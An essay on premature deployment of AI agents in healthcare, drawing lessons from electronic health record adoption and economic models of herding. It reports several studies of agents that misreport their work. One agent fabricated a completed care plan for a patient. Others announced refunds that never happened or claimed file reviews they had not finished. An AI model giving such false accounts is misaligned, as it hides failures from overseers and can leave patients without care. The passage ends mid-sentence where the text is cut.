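# Deploying AI agents in high-stakes work before they are reliable: lessons from electronic health records

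## What it means to deploy an AI agent too early

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through several steps, using tools and changing things in the world, without a person directing each step. A system that reads a patient's chart, fills in the insurer's form and submits it is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a letter to the insurer is not. Organizations now give agents high-stakes work, meaning work in which a single error can injure someone, break the law or cause a large loss that is hard to reverse. Some do so before they have good evidence that the agent is reliable enough for the job.

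Medical referrals are a typical example. *Assort Health Launches AI Agent to Automate End-to-End Referral Conversion* (Pennic, 2026) describes a commercial agent that processes referrals to specialists, matches patients with providers and handles the scheduling. *χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on related work in a simulator of 20 healthcare apps. One agent was given a referral for a 79-year-old woman with a substance use disorder and depression who had lost her housing. It had to read her chart, call her, assess her and file a care plan. The software kept rejecting the agent's entries because of a badly formatted date. After several attempts, the agent abandoned the forms and wrote a "Completed Care Management Workflow" that included the woman's consent, her assessments and a final plan. The system had saved none of it, but a nurse who read only the summary would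 have had no reason to call the patient.

That agent was among the weakest in the study, and this kind of invention made up only 0.8% of the 5,886 failed runs. Agents far more often left out a required step (23.3% of failures). One gathered the evidence for a request for a shoulder operation, but saved the request form blank and stopped without submitting it, even though the software listed 16 missing fields.

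Other studies, however, find that misleading reports are common. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. Agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures the closing message announced a refund, cancellation or other result that had not happened. Newer models have the same problem. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked twelve models to review sets of files. In 67.9% of runs the agent did not open every file, and in four-fifths of those runs its final report either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unopened files. Claude Fable 5 opened every file more often than any other model, yet it claimed a complete review in 39 of its 53 incomplete runs. Users also report this problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) counted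 679 user reports, 10.3% of the total, of agents that misdescribed their own actions. People who post complaints are not a random sample, so that figure is not an error rate.

A silent failure is an error after which the system reports success or reports nothing. This matters so much in high-stakes work because the usual defence is for somebody to notice the error, and the system gives them no warning.

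### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do on a good attempt, and researchers usually report it as an average success rate. Reliability is how consistently the system succeeds across repeated runs and changed conditions, and how predictable and limited its failures are. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that an average success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails equally often but at random. A manager can give a person the tasks the first agent is known to fail, but can't tell in advance which tasks the second will fail.

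In hospital simulations, the best agent that Chen and colleagues tested resolved 28.0% of tasks on a single attempt, and 18.7% when it had to succeed on all three attempts. So about a third of its successes came on tasks that it failed on another try with the same instructions.

A high score can also mislead when it counts steps rather than whole tasks. *HealthAdminBench* (Bedi, Welch and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on copies of a patient record system, two insurer portals and a fax service. GPT-5.4, running on OpenAI's own computer-use software, got 82.8% of the individual steps right but finished only 36 of 135 tasks (27%). The average task had between 12 and 13 steps to check. If errors were independent, an agent with that step score would finish only about 9% of tasks without a mistake. GPT-5.4 did better than that because its errors were concentrated in the hard tasks.

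### When a launch is premature

Bedi and colleagues warn that "premature deployment" of agents risks errors with financial or clinical consequences. Here, deployment is premature if the available evidence does not show that the system's errors will be rare, caught or mild enough for its real-world use, whether or not anything goes wrong.

Those three conditions trade off against each other, so a less accurate agent can be safer to deploy if its errors are caught. In an invented example, a clinic sends 10,000 referrals a year through an agent. If the agent loses one referral in 500 and nobody checks, 20 patients are left waiting for a call that will not come. An agent that loses one in 50 drops 200 referrals, but if the clinic compares the agent's reports with the specialists' queues every evening and finds 95% of the gaps, only ten patients are left waiting.

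However, a check has to look at the right evidence. Advani had other AI models read the conversations and judge whether the agent had finished the job. None scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, apparently because the agent's confident closing message persuaded them too. In the one setting where a simulated customer could verify the result independently, false reports of success made up 3% of failures, compared with 45% and 47% in the other two. Advani does not claim that this single setting proves that verification caused the difference.

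The hardest condition to establish is that an agent's failures are mild. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes agent failures as mostly benign with a few catastrophic ones, and a short trial can easily miss the catastrophic ones. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does terrible damage the other 1% would still have a good average.

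Whether a launch was premature depends on the evidence available at the time, whatever happens afterward. Suppose the clinic's pilot covered 300 referrals and lost none. By the usual rule of thumb for a run with no failures (divide three by the number of trials), the true loss rate could still be as high as 1%, or 100 referrals a year. If the clinic launches without an evening check and then loses only two, it still launched prematurely, and either was lucky or had a better agent than it knew. A clinic did not launch prematurely if it had measured the one-in-50 rate, built the check, accepted ten losses as better than its old process, and then lost ten.

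The comparison with the old process matters because people lose referrals too, and a standard of zero errors would rule out staff as well as agents. When Chen and colleagues gave 15 of their tasks to a healthcare worker, the worker completed 13. They also note that care management referrals can queue for weeks. Patients are not necessarily safe while they wait.

*Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, 2026) reports that the cancer center is extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its North Carolina locations. In the pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. That drop reflects a lighter load for nurses, but whether the extension is premature depends mainly on how often the agent kept urgent callers from reaching a nurse and how soon somebody found out.

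### Why electronic health records are a useful comparison

Evidence about AI agents in hospitals is recent, but the adoption of electronic health records (EHRs) offers about twenty years of evidence on a related problem. An EHR is the software in which a hospital or practice keeps patient records and through which staff order and document care. *Recent Advances in AI and GenAI for Health Informatics* describes the EHR as replacing the paper file and holding diagnoses, test results, medications, vaccinations and treatment plans. Clinicians enter orders for drugs, tests and referrals in a part of the EHR called computerized order entry (CPOE), which sends each order to the pharmacy, laboratory or department that will carry it out. Order entry strengthens the comparison with agents because a mistaken electronic order goes straight to the people who will act on it, whereas a mistake in a paper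 chart has no effect until someone reads it.

Hospitals bought electronic health records (EHRs) in a hurry, with subsidies from a 2009 law, and used them in dangerous work. Only a small fraction of US hospitals had an EHR in 2009, but nearly all did by 2019. Researchers and government auditors studied what followed, including the problems. CEPR (2025), a Washington think tank, compares today's argument over medical AI to the one thirty years ago about whether EHRs would cut costs and improve care.

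*Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* (Maw, Pandita and Burden, 2026) gives the best reason to think the lessons of EHRs carry over to AI agents. It grants that EHRs improved standardization and safety, and it attributes the harms (lost time, mental overload, risks to patients) largely to poor design and implementation rather than to the technology itself. If that is right, organizations can cause similar harms with any software they design or introduce poorly. *Déjà Vu?* (Poon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) draws five lessons from the EHR years, none of them specific to medical records: respect the human element, build strong governance, adapt leadership and culture, prepare the workforce, and build for the long term.

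This diagnosis is less reassuring for agents than for EHRs. A well-designed EHR, properly introduced, mostly does what its users tell it to, but an agent can report a care plan that does not exist even after an excellent rollout.

### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

Poon and colleagues also name three ways in which the AI era differs from the EHR era: the regulatory and legislative context, a workforce with less capacity to absorb new work, and a faster pace of change.

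The EHR years are a less useful guide to AI because regulation differs. The 2009 law gave hospitals money with conditions attached, so the federal government influenced what they bought and how they used it. Buyers of AI have had much less government guidance. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* complained that, without unified guidance, each health system must judge for itself whether an AI tool is safe, and that health systems lack the expertise and resources to protect patients from AI harms. Brian Spisak of Harvard told an industry conference, as Healthcare Dive reported, that under the current administration "the brakes have come off and the accelerator has come down". EHR history therefore shows what happens when a government pushes buyers to move quickly. It is less informative about haste with other causes, and relying on it probably leads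 us to overestimate the chance that an outside body will notice problems.

The EHR years are a better guide to the effects on the workforce, though they more likely understate those effects than exaggerate them, because staff were less tired then. Poon and colleagues list clinician burnout and workarounds (informal practices that staff adopt because a system does not fit the work) among the unintended consequences of EHRs. Any plan that relies on staff to catch an agent's errors depends on the same limited attention. Slides published by the National Academies describe a physician signing an AI-written note in five seconds between patients, and monitoring dashboards that no one has the staff to act on. The slides also cite a comparison of six AI note-taking products, all of which made errors.

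EHRs added typing, but agents may take work away, so the EHR experience could be a poor guide to how much clerical work agents will create. The Duke pilot found that agents reduced work on calls, and OntarioMD, a Canadian organization that helps doctors adopt digital tools, expects AI note-taking and decision support to save five to 15 hours a week. The work may instead shift to checking, which is harder to see on a timesheet and easier to skip.

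The comparison with EHRs is also weaker because AI is spreading faster. EHRs took about a decade to spread, and each hospital had a go-live, the day it switched its real work to the new system, so researchers could compare results before and after. AI tools often have no such date. Maw and colleagues cite a survey in which two-thirds of hospitalists (doctors who care for hospital inpatients) already used AI in clinical work, largely outside anything their health system had set up. OntarioMD concludes that the long design phases of the EHR years are finished, and that months of committee process are now a risk. That argument is fair for a note-taking tool whose output a doctor reads before signing, but much weaker for an agent that acts before anyone reads its output. The EHR years still show which preparations mattered, but they are a poor guide to how much time an organization will have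 for them.

An EHR follows fixed rules, so the same order entered the same way in the same version gives the same result. A hospital that finds a fault can therefore reproduce it, report it and confirm the repair. An agent's output varies from run to run and, Maw and colleagues add, with the wording of the request, so passing one test is weak evidence that it is reliable. An EHR also leaves the decision to a clinician, who may notice a problem before acting, whereas an agent is meant to act itself. For both reasons, experience with EHRs is too optimistic a guide to how readily people will notice agents' errors.

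A vendor can also replace the model inside an agent within weeks. Chen and colleagues ran two successive versions of the same model, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, in the same software on the same tasks. The newer version resolved more care management tasks (32.0%, up from 24.0%) but fewer insurers' reviews of treatment requests (17.3%, down from 41.3%). With 25 tasks of each kind, the exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. But a hospital or insurer that had tested the older version on those reviews and then accepted the upgrade would have been relying on results for a system it no longer had. Some EHR upgrades broke things too, but they did not usually cause unintended changes in how well the software did every part of its job at once.

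## Why competition and reputation lead organizations to deploy early

No law pays American hospitals to use generative AI, software that writes a note or summarizes a chart on request. Yet hospitals have adopted it faster than they adopted EHRs between 2011 and 2014, when the federal government offered them large payments to do so (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). Something other than a subsidy must be driving adoption, and economists and sociologists had proposed several explanations long before there were AI agents to deploy.

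### Racing a rival

An organization in a race is under pressure to deploy early because a competitor might deploy first. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies firms that can all adopt the same technology and can see when the others do. The firms know that the cost of adopting falls over time.

An invented example with two hospital groups shows why organizations may deploy an agent early even when they judge it correctly. An agent that books appointments is worth 5 to either group. Launching it costs 7 now, because staff must clean up after its errors, and will cost 4 next year, when a better model makes fewer. A group that launches a year ahead also takes patients worth 4 from the other. If both wait, each ends up with 5 − 4 = 1. If one launches now while the other waits, it gets 5 + 4 − 7 = 2 and leaves the other with 5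 − 4 − 4 = −3. If both launch now, each gets 5 − 7 = −2. Each group does better by launching now whatever the other does, so both launch and lose 2, although each would have gained 1 if both had waited.

Fudenberg and Tirole let firms adopt at any time. With two firms, the threat of being beaten brings the first adoption forward until the leader does no better than the follower. With more than two, their payoffs may not be equal. They also found that if the gain from going first is small enough, the firms can all adopt late without any of them wanting to jump ahead. In the example, a group gains by jumping a year ahead only if the lead is worth more than 3. If the lead wins patients worth only 2, the group ends up with 0 instead of 1.

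How well this explains hospitals' behavior depends on how much a hospital gains by launching first. Few patients probably choose a hospital for its scheduling software, but doctors may care more about the tools they work with. In the This Week Health article *From Nothing to Ubiquitous*, Jake Lancaster, chief medical information officer at Baptist Memorial Health Care, said that recruiting physicians will become very hard for hospitals without an ambient scribe, which is software that listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note. But that is a penalty for adopting last, so a hospital can avoid it and still wait to learn from several others' experience.

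### Failing in company

Managers make a firm's decisions, and they have their own careers to think about. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers can rationally copy each other's investments while ignoring good information of their own.

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, some managers are able and get useful private information about an investment, while others get noise. Nobody knows which managers are able, including the managers, so employers judge each one by what they chose and how it turned out. Able managers tend to agree because they are looking at the same facts, so a manager who contradicts an earlier one raises the suspicion that one of the two is not able. Agreeing is safer, and if the investment fails, employers are more inclined to blame bad luck because the managers failed together. Scharfstein and Stein call this herding inefficient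 for society but rational for the manager. In a published comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that, except in degenerate cases, herding occurs in the same model even when able managers are no more likely than others to agree.

Reputational herding is copying what others do because failing alongside others damages a manager's reputation less than failing alone. In a hypothetical example, a hospital is considering an agent that has a 50% chance of working. Its rivals are deploying the same agent, so it will either work at all of the hospitals or fail at all of them.

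| | Agent works (0.5) | Agent fails (0.5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital, if it deploys | +10 | −15 | −2.5 |
| Hospital, if it waits | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Manager, if deploying along with rivals | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Manager, if holding back | −8 | +1 | −3.5 |

The hospital would do better to wait, but its manager has an incentive to deploy, because the manager's worst outcome is to have held back while everyone else succeeded. A manager who holds back because they correctly expect a failure gets little credit, since the hospital doesn't notice a loss it avoided.

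The same figures show how much evidence it would take to change the manager's mind. If *p* is the chance that the agent works, the hospital gains on average from deploying when 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*) is above zero, that is, when *p* is above 0.6. The manager prefers to deploy when −2(1 − *p*) is greater than −8*p* + (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* is above 3/11, or about 0.27. If a careful pilot cut the estimate from 50% to 35%, the hospital's expected loss from deploying would grow from 2.5 to 6.25, but the manager would still deploy.

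A board could fix this by raising a manager's penalty for a shared failure from 2 to more than 7, or by cutting the penalty for holding back and missing a success from 8 to less than 3. The second is probably easier, because the board can promise it in writing before anyone knows whether the agent works.

### Treating other people's choices as evidence

Organizations can also herd when nobody has a rival to beat or a reputation to protect. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) model people who only want to make the right choice. They choose one after another, each with some private evidence, and can see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them.

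Suppose hospitals decide in turn whether to deploy an agent that is as likely to be good as bad. Each runs a small trial that gives the right answer 60% of the time. The first hospital does what its trial suggests. The second can infer the first one's result from its decision. If the second hospital's own trial agrees, it makes the same choice. If not, the evidence is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin.

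Now suppose the first two hospitals adopted and the third has a bad trial. It knows that the first had a good trial, and that the second either had a good one too or had a bad one and adopted on a coin toss. Together, the two adoptions outweigh the third hospital's bad trial, leaving a 53% chance that the agent is good, so it adopts. It would have adopted whatever its trial showed, so the fourth hospital learns nothing from its decision and is in the same position, as is every later hospital. Bikhchandani and colleagues call this an informational cascade.

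Cascades start quickly and are often wrong. In this model, if each trial is right 60% of the time, there is a 76% chance that a cascade has begun after only two hospitals, and a 37% chance that hospitals settle on the wrong choice. A hospital that ignored the others and trusted its own trial would be wrong 40% of the time, so hospitals learn almost nothing from their combined experience. If 100 hospitals had shared their trial results and gone with the majority, they would have been wrong only about 2% of the time.

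The mistake happens because people see earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Bikhchandani and colleagues compare their queue with one in which everyone also sees the earlier evidence, and in that queue enough bad results eventually change people's decisions. Even an ordinary cascade rests on so little evidence that a modest amount of new public information can break it. So a hospital that publishes its pilot results helps the hospitals that decide after it in a way that a press release about a launch can't.

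The model generously assumes that every hospital runs a trial. *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI*, a commentary from the National Academy of Medicine, says that few institutions can specify the performance thresholds that would make them reassess an AI system, and that those approving systems have broadly treated deployment, rather than patient benefit, as the goal. These claims are judgments, not measurements. If they are even half right, though, many early adopters had no evidence for later hospitals to infer from their decisions, and a hospital that counts adopters is partly counting managers who were protecting themselves.

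### Copying to look legitimate

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell gave three reasons why organizations in the same field become so alike. Organizations submit to others they depend on, as hospitals later did when federal subsidies and penalties pushed them toward EHRs. They hire professionals with the same training and idea of good practice. And when they are uncertain what to do, they copy organizations that seem successful.

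Copying matters most for AI agents. An organization that copies others is trying to look right to regulators, funders, recruits and patients. Its leaders may know very little about whether the agent works, but they know what a respected hospital looks like. *Unlocking the "Iron Cage" of Corporate Conformity*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article on Powell's work, describes how he used to see colorfully dressed students dash into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. The students didn't need to believe that the clothes would make them better at the job. Similarly, a hospital that buys an agent to look modern doesn't need to believe that the agent works, so news that it performs badly may have little effect on the hospital's decision.

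DiMaggio and Powell also noticed that consulting firms carry the same models from one organization to the next. Consultancies still do this, and they also publish surveys that show executives what other organizations are doing. For earlier adoption figures, *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) cites web pages from Deloitte and McKinsey, consultancies that sell advice on adopting AI. According to those pages, a quarter of 100 leading health care organizations already used generative AI in 2023, and three-quarters were experimenting with it or planning to expand it. These figures don't measure how well the tools worked, but they give executives the impression that a leading organization ought to have some.

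### When to deploy, pilot or wait

Waiting is not necessarily wiser than launching early. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares the two with a third choice, a limited pilot. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI and business software, and discloses that the subject could affect the firm's holdings.

The model has two periods. The value of using AI for one period is *A* × *k* × *m*, where *A* is the importance of the task, *k* is the firm's skill at using AI and *m* is the quality of the best models available. A firm that deploys now expects

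$$D = Ak_0m_0 - I + \delta A(k_0+d)\,[m_0+\rho(\mu-m_0)]$$

Here *I* is the one-time cost of deployment, δ discounts the second period, *d* is the skill the firm gains from live use, and μ is the expected quality of the next period's models. The important term is ρ, the share of the improvement in models that the installed system can absorb without a costly rebuild. A firm that waits sees the new models first and then deploys only if doing so is profitable. Running a pilot keeps that choice open and, for a small cost, builds skill in the meantime.

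Tewari's illustrative numbers set today's model quality at 1, the cost of deployment at 2 and the cost of a pilot at 0.12. The firm's skill starts at 0.8. Live use adds 0.2 to it and a pilot adds 0.4. These are the results, in units of net value to the firm:

| Expected quality of future models | Share of improvement captured (ρ) | Deploy | Pilot | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.054 | −0.103 | 0.000 |
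| 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.098 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.358 | 0.117 | 0.014 |
| 2.4 | 0.2 | 0.016 | 0.726 | 0.160 |
| 2.4 | 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.726 | 0.160 |

Faster progress can be a reason to delay full deployment. For a system that captures only a fifth of future improvement, raising the expected quality of future models from 1.8 to 2.4 increases the value of deploying today by 0.114, but increases the value of a pilot by 0.609. Greater uncertainty can also be a reason to delay. If the range of forecasts widens around the same average, the value of deploying does not change, but piloting and waiting become more valuable because a firm that has not committed can reject a disappointing model.

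The model also allows for learning from live use. In the second row of the table, if the firm learned as much from live use as from a pilot (0.4 instead of 0.2), deploying would be worth 0.122 and would narrowly beat the pilot. The choice therefore depends a good deal on whether an organization learns things from real work that it could not learn from a trial. With agents it probably learns some, since rare failures may only appear after many uses. But Tewari assumes that the firm can tell what went wrong, which is harder when the agent wrongly reports success.

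Competition enters the model only as a cost of delay, which Tewari subtracts from the value of piloting or waiting. In the second row of the table, a cost above 0.215, about a tenth of the price of deployment, is enough to make the firm deploy at once, even though it expects to lose 0.098. Tewari leaves out managers' own incentives and the response of rivals, which is central to Fudenberg and Tirole's analysis. For high-stakes work, the most serious omission is harm to patients. The model counts only the firm's gains and losses, so an early launch can be the best choice in the table even if it is premature.

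Other researchers worry that hospitals adopt AI too little. In *The partial adoption trap*, Ercole (2026) argues that tools which could change how a whole clinic works get stuck in limited use. The main example is the ambient scribe, software that drafts notes from a doctor's conversation with a patient. A doctor can reject it, use it to save time on notes, or reorganize the working day around it and see more patients. Reorganizing is worthwhile only when enough colleagues do it too. Until then, the booking system still uses the old schedule, and everyone has to work around the doctor who changed.

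Ercole's model of doctors imitating one another has two stable outcomes. Either all the doctors reorganize their work, or they all use the scribe for convenience and the clinic gains no capacity. Doctors end up in the second outcome from most starting points, and more easily if they suspect that the hospital will keep the gains for itself. Adoption rates look equally high in both outcomes. Ercole presents no data, so this explanation of what hospitals see is possible but not yet demonstrated.

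A hospital can launch a tool too early and also use it too shallowly, but the two worries lead to different views of failed launches. In Ercole's model, an attempt that gets enough doctors to reorganize, even briefly, makes the next attempt permanently easier, provided that trust doesn't wear away faster than these gains build up. That would be an argument for starting early. But the model assumes that the tool always helps the doctor who uses it, which is a safer assumption for a scribe than for an agent, whose errors are the main reason to hold back.

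### What hospitals have done

The best adoption figures come from American Hospital Association surveys. The association sends them to hospital chief executives and asks them to pass the questions to whoever knows most about the hospital's technology. About half of hospitals answer, and researchers weight the answers to represent the rest. Everson and colleagues found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI inside their EHR in 2024 and that another 24.7% planned to within a year. Richwine and colleagues report that 77% used generative AI in 2025, but that figure includes tools outside the EHR. The comparable figure is 61%, slightly above the 56% that the plans implied.

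Much of this use falls short of an agent acting alone. Ambient scribes were the most common generative use in 2025, at 73% of hospitals. Software that generates requests for an insurer's prior approval, which 30% of hospitals used, is closer to the agents that Chen and colleagues tested, and 32% had a chatbot for patients. The survey does not record whether anyone checks the prior-approval requests before they go out.

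The evidence that early adopters were less careful is mixed. Everson and colleagues asked hospitals whether they tested most of their older predictive tools (which forecast things like a patient's risk of readmission) for accuracy, tested them for bias, and monitored them after launch. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40.2% already used generative AI, compared with 61.1% of those that did only one. The gap narrowed to 12.1 percentage points when the researchers compared similar hospitals and left out those with no plans to adopt within a year. This fits the idea that thorough checking takes time and that hospitals under pressure skip some of it. But only 28.2% of hospitals that did none of the three used generative AI, so adoption doesn't simply rise as checking falls. A hospital that rarely tested its predictive tools may also still have tested its AI scribe.

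Everson and colleagues think the speed probably reflects "social, institutional, and mimetic processes", alongside the hope of relieving tired clinicians and seeing more patients. The word "mimetic" comes from DiMaggio and Powell. This is the researchers' interpretation, as the survey had no questions about rivals, reputations or reasons. They also say that their associations do not indicate causation.

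In 2025, hospitals using software from Epic, the largest US EHR vendor, were about 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI than similar hospitals with another vendor. Members of multi-hospital systems were 16 points more likely to use it than independent hospitals. For an Epic hospital, adopting a new tool may mean little more than adding to software its staff already use, and a hospital in a large system may not have made the decision itself.

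*Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (Yang and Graetz, 2026) covers only Epic customers, so all the hospitals have the same records vendor. By June 2025, 62.6% of 2,784 Epic hospitals had adopted an ambient scribe. That is probably a little high, because Yang and Graetz counted every hospital in a health system that had adopted one or was still installing it. Three products accounted for more than 80% of the installations. Hospitals copying one another would produce that concentration, but so would those three products being better or easier to connect.

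Adoption was highest where staff were busiest, at 73.1% in the quarter of hospitals with the most work per employee, compared with 61.7% in the quarter with the least. This suggests a real need for relief, which is a good reason to buy a scribe. Hospitals with higher profit margins also adopted more. Yet only 28.8% of for-profit hospitals had a scribe, compared with 70.2% of nonprofits, which fits poorly with the idea that commercial rivalry drives adoption. The gap may fit DiMaggio and Powell's prediction that organizations with vaguer goals copy others more, since a nonprofit hospital's goals are harder to measure than profit. Yang and Graetz suggest more simply that for-profit owners may be less willing to pay now for an uncertain return.

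### What executives say about their reasons

Hospital executives talk as though they feel the pressure. Lancaster told This Week Health that every health system he had networked with in the previous six months was using ambient scribes. This is the sort of information that starts a cascade, because it covers who adopted the tools but not how well they worked. It also overstates how widespread they are, since about a quarter of hospitals in the 2025 national survey did not report using one. Colin Banas, another executive in the same article, agreed that the tools had caught on quickly, but he works for DrFirst, which sells software to health care providers.

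The executives in Newsweek's *Health Systems' New AI Dilemma* (2025) gave a calmer account. Many said they tried a tool in one department, collected feedback and made changes before extending it. This is close to what Tewari recommends, but a sensible executive would tell a reporter the same thing whether or not it was true.

Atobishi and Nosratabadi (2026), in *Dynamic Capabilities for AI-Enabled Exploration*, surveyed 245 senior executives in Saudi Arabia, where the state is pressing firms to digitize. They found that the link between a firm's readiness (its money and technical skill) and its use of AI to experiment with new products was stronger where executives felt more competitive pressure. Pressure therefore went along with more experimentation among prepared firms, which is a more benign picture than firms racing or copying one another. However, the executives rated their own firms,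 and the study measured experimentation, which need not involve deploying anything in high-stakes work.

On this evidence, pressure accompanies the rapid adoption of AI, but nobody has shown that it causes hospitals to deploy too early. To show that, researchers would need to know when each hospital's rivals launched their tools and what test results the hospital had when it launched its own. The Hospital Association's survey now covers several years, so it could supply part of this data and let researchers check whether hospitals tend to adopt AI soon after their neighbors do. They would still have to rule out other explanations, such as one vendor pitching to every hospital in the area at the same time.

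## How subsidies and deadlines hurried electronic health records

Nobody has measured how much rivalry hurries hospitals into adopting AI, but researchers know a good deal about what hurried them into adopting electronic records. Until 2009, hospitals mostly felt pressure to protect their reputations. After that, the federal government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records by certain dates, and later cut its payments to those that hadn't.

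### Pressure without money

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, published *To Err Is Human*, which drew public attention to how often medical errors injure patients. A year later the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, founded the Leapfrog Group to use large employers' buying power to make hospitals safer. Computerized order entry was one of the group's first three demands, because software can check a drug order for mistakes before anyone fills it. According to *Reducing patients’ risk may lead hospitals to bow to pressure*, a trade article, the group's 60 or so members provided health benefits to more than 20 million Americans and would not send patients to hospitals that ignored its guidelines.

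According to Relias Media's *The Leapfrog Group's CPOE patient safety standard*, doctors had to enter drug orders in a system linked to error-checking software and acknowledge a warning before overriding it. The hospital also had to show, on test cases, that its system caught at least half of common serious prescribing errors. This last requirement was sensible because it concerned the system as the hospital actually ran it. But the test took years to develop, and in the meantime the Leapfrog Group scored hospitals on their survey answers.

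California Healthline's *Few Hospitals Installing Computerized Order Entry Systems* reports that less than 1% of private hospitals fully met the standard, and that doctors at Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles rebelled against a new system they called "too great a distraction".

The Commonwealth Fund's *Overcoming Barriers to Adopting and Implementing Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems* summarizes 2002 interviews with top managers at 26 hospitals. The managers suggested using public anger over medical errors and the threat of losing market share to win support for a project that cost $3 million to $10 million. So they felt this pressure, but partly saw it as a way to argue for something they already wanted. The researchers could not recruit any hospital that wasn't considering order entry. The managers also complained that many products did not fit their hospitals, that others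 were underdeveloped or nearly obsolete, and that some vendors had no expertise in order entry. Some hospitals had dropped their plans because they feared a revolt by doctors.

Ford, McAlearney and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting computerized physician order entry system adoption in US hospitals*, estimated how long adoption would take at that pace. They used the Bass model, a standard way to forecast the spread of a new product. If *F* is the share of hospitals that have already adopted, the share that adopts in the next year is

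$$(p + qF)(1 - F)$$

Here *p* is the strength of outside influences, such as Leapfrog's demands, and *q* is the strength of imitation. For CT scanners *q* was 0.367, so once 10% of hospitals had a scanner, imitation alone would have added about 3.3 percentage points in a year. Ford and colleagues found that imitation was weaker for order entry than for scanners. Their best estimate was that order entry would not reach 80% of urban hospitals until 2029, and their most pessimistic was that it would reach only 20% by 2038. They fitted these curves to three years of survey data, so the long-range projections are very rough.

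Hospitals may well have been watching one another and deciding to wait. Ford and colleagues mention reports of several costly failures, and in 2005 doctors reported that deaths had risen at a children's hospital in Pittsburgh after it began using computerized order entry.

### What the government paid for

In 2004 President George W. Bush set a goal of moving health care to electronic records by 2014. IEEE Spectrum's *The Doctor Will See Your Electronic Health Record Now* reports that over the next four years Congress approved a little over $150 million for demonstration projects and administration. Meanwhile RAND, a research organization, forecast that electronic records would save the country very large sums. In February 2009 Congress passed an economic stimulus law that included the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which had a budget of $49 billion.

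Only some types of hospital could get the money. As the American Hospital Association (2016) explained, ordinary acute-care hospitals and small rural "critical access" hospitals qualified for payments from both Medicare and Medicaid, the federal programs for older and poorer patients. Children's and cancer hospitals qualified only through Medicaid, and psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term care hospitals did not qualify at all.

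Office-based doctors could also take part, but participating physicians received an average of $31,000, compared with $3.3 million for participating hospitals, according to *Reconsidering hospital EHR adoption at the dawn of HITECH* (Everson, Rubin and Friedman, 2020). About 98% of eligible hospitals joined, compared with 60% of eligible office-based providers, and many physicians left after 2013. In all, the government paid out $38 billion. It gave another $720 million, less than 2% of that sum, to regional centers that helped hospitals and practices install the systems.

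To earn the money, a hospital or doctor had to show "meaningful use" of a certified product. *Association of the Meaningful Use Electronic Health Record Incentive Program* describes three increasingly demanding stages. The first required clinicians to meet 15 core objectives for recording and reporting information electronically. The second required more functions and encouraged clinicians to use the information to improve care. Payments began in 2011, and from 2015 the government cut reimbursements to those who had not taken part.

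Each stage was all or nothing, so meeting most of the objectives earned no more than meeting none. With fixed deadlines, this gave hospitals a strong reason to switch on every required function in time and much less reason to make any of them work well. *The digital divide among U.S. Hospitals delivering health services to populations* criticizes the program for requiring digital processes, such as sending a set number of secure messages, without requiring better results for patients. Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2023) report in *Pre-pandemic assessment* that even in 2020, 40% of hospitals had trouble meeting all the criteria in the time allowed, by the hospitals' own account.

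To protect buyers, certification required a vendor to attest that its product met the government's criteria and to pass tests by an approved independent body. But the testers examined the product before any hospital had installed it, and a hospital's own configuration can change how well an EHR catches errors. Although the program also included checks after installation, *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* judges that they "were never effective".

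### What the program put off

Officials deliberately postponed the exchange of records between different systems, following an unofficial rule that systems had to become operational before they became interoperable. According to IEEE Spectrum, officials feared that early standards would lock the industry into outdated methods, and hospitals had little commercial interest in sharing, since a patient whose records move easily can move to a competitor. The concern about early standards was reasonable, but by the time officials returned to the problem, hospitals had already bought and customized systems that were hard to connect. Recent government data show that 70% of hospitals exchange patient data at least sometimes, but only 43% do so regularly.

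Security also came late. Between 2009 and 2023, health care organizations reported 5,887 breaches of 500 records or more, which exposed about 520 million records. Not all of these breaches involved an EHR, and paper records can go missing too, but thieves can steal a million electronic records from another country. Tom Leary of the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society, an industry association, told IEEE Spectrum that "security was an afterthought".

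### How much of the rise was due to the law

The usual starting figure is that 9% of hospitals had an EHR in 2008. Everson, Rubin and Friedman went back to the survey behind it and found that the 9% were hospitals that had all ten functions on a list, in at least one unit. A hospital with nine of the ten counted as having no EHR. Other ways of counting give very different answers:

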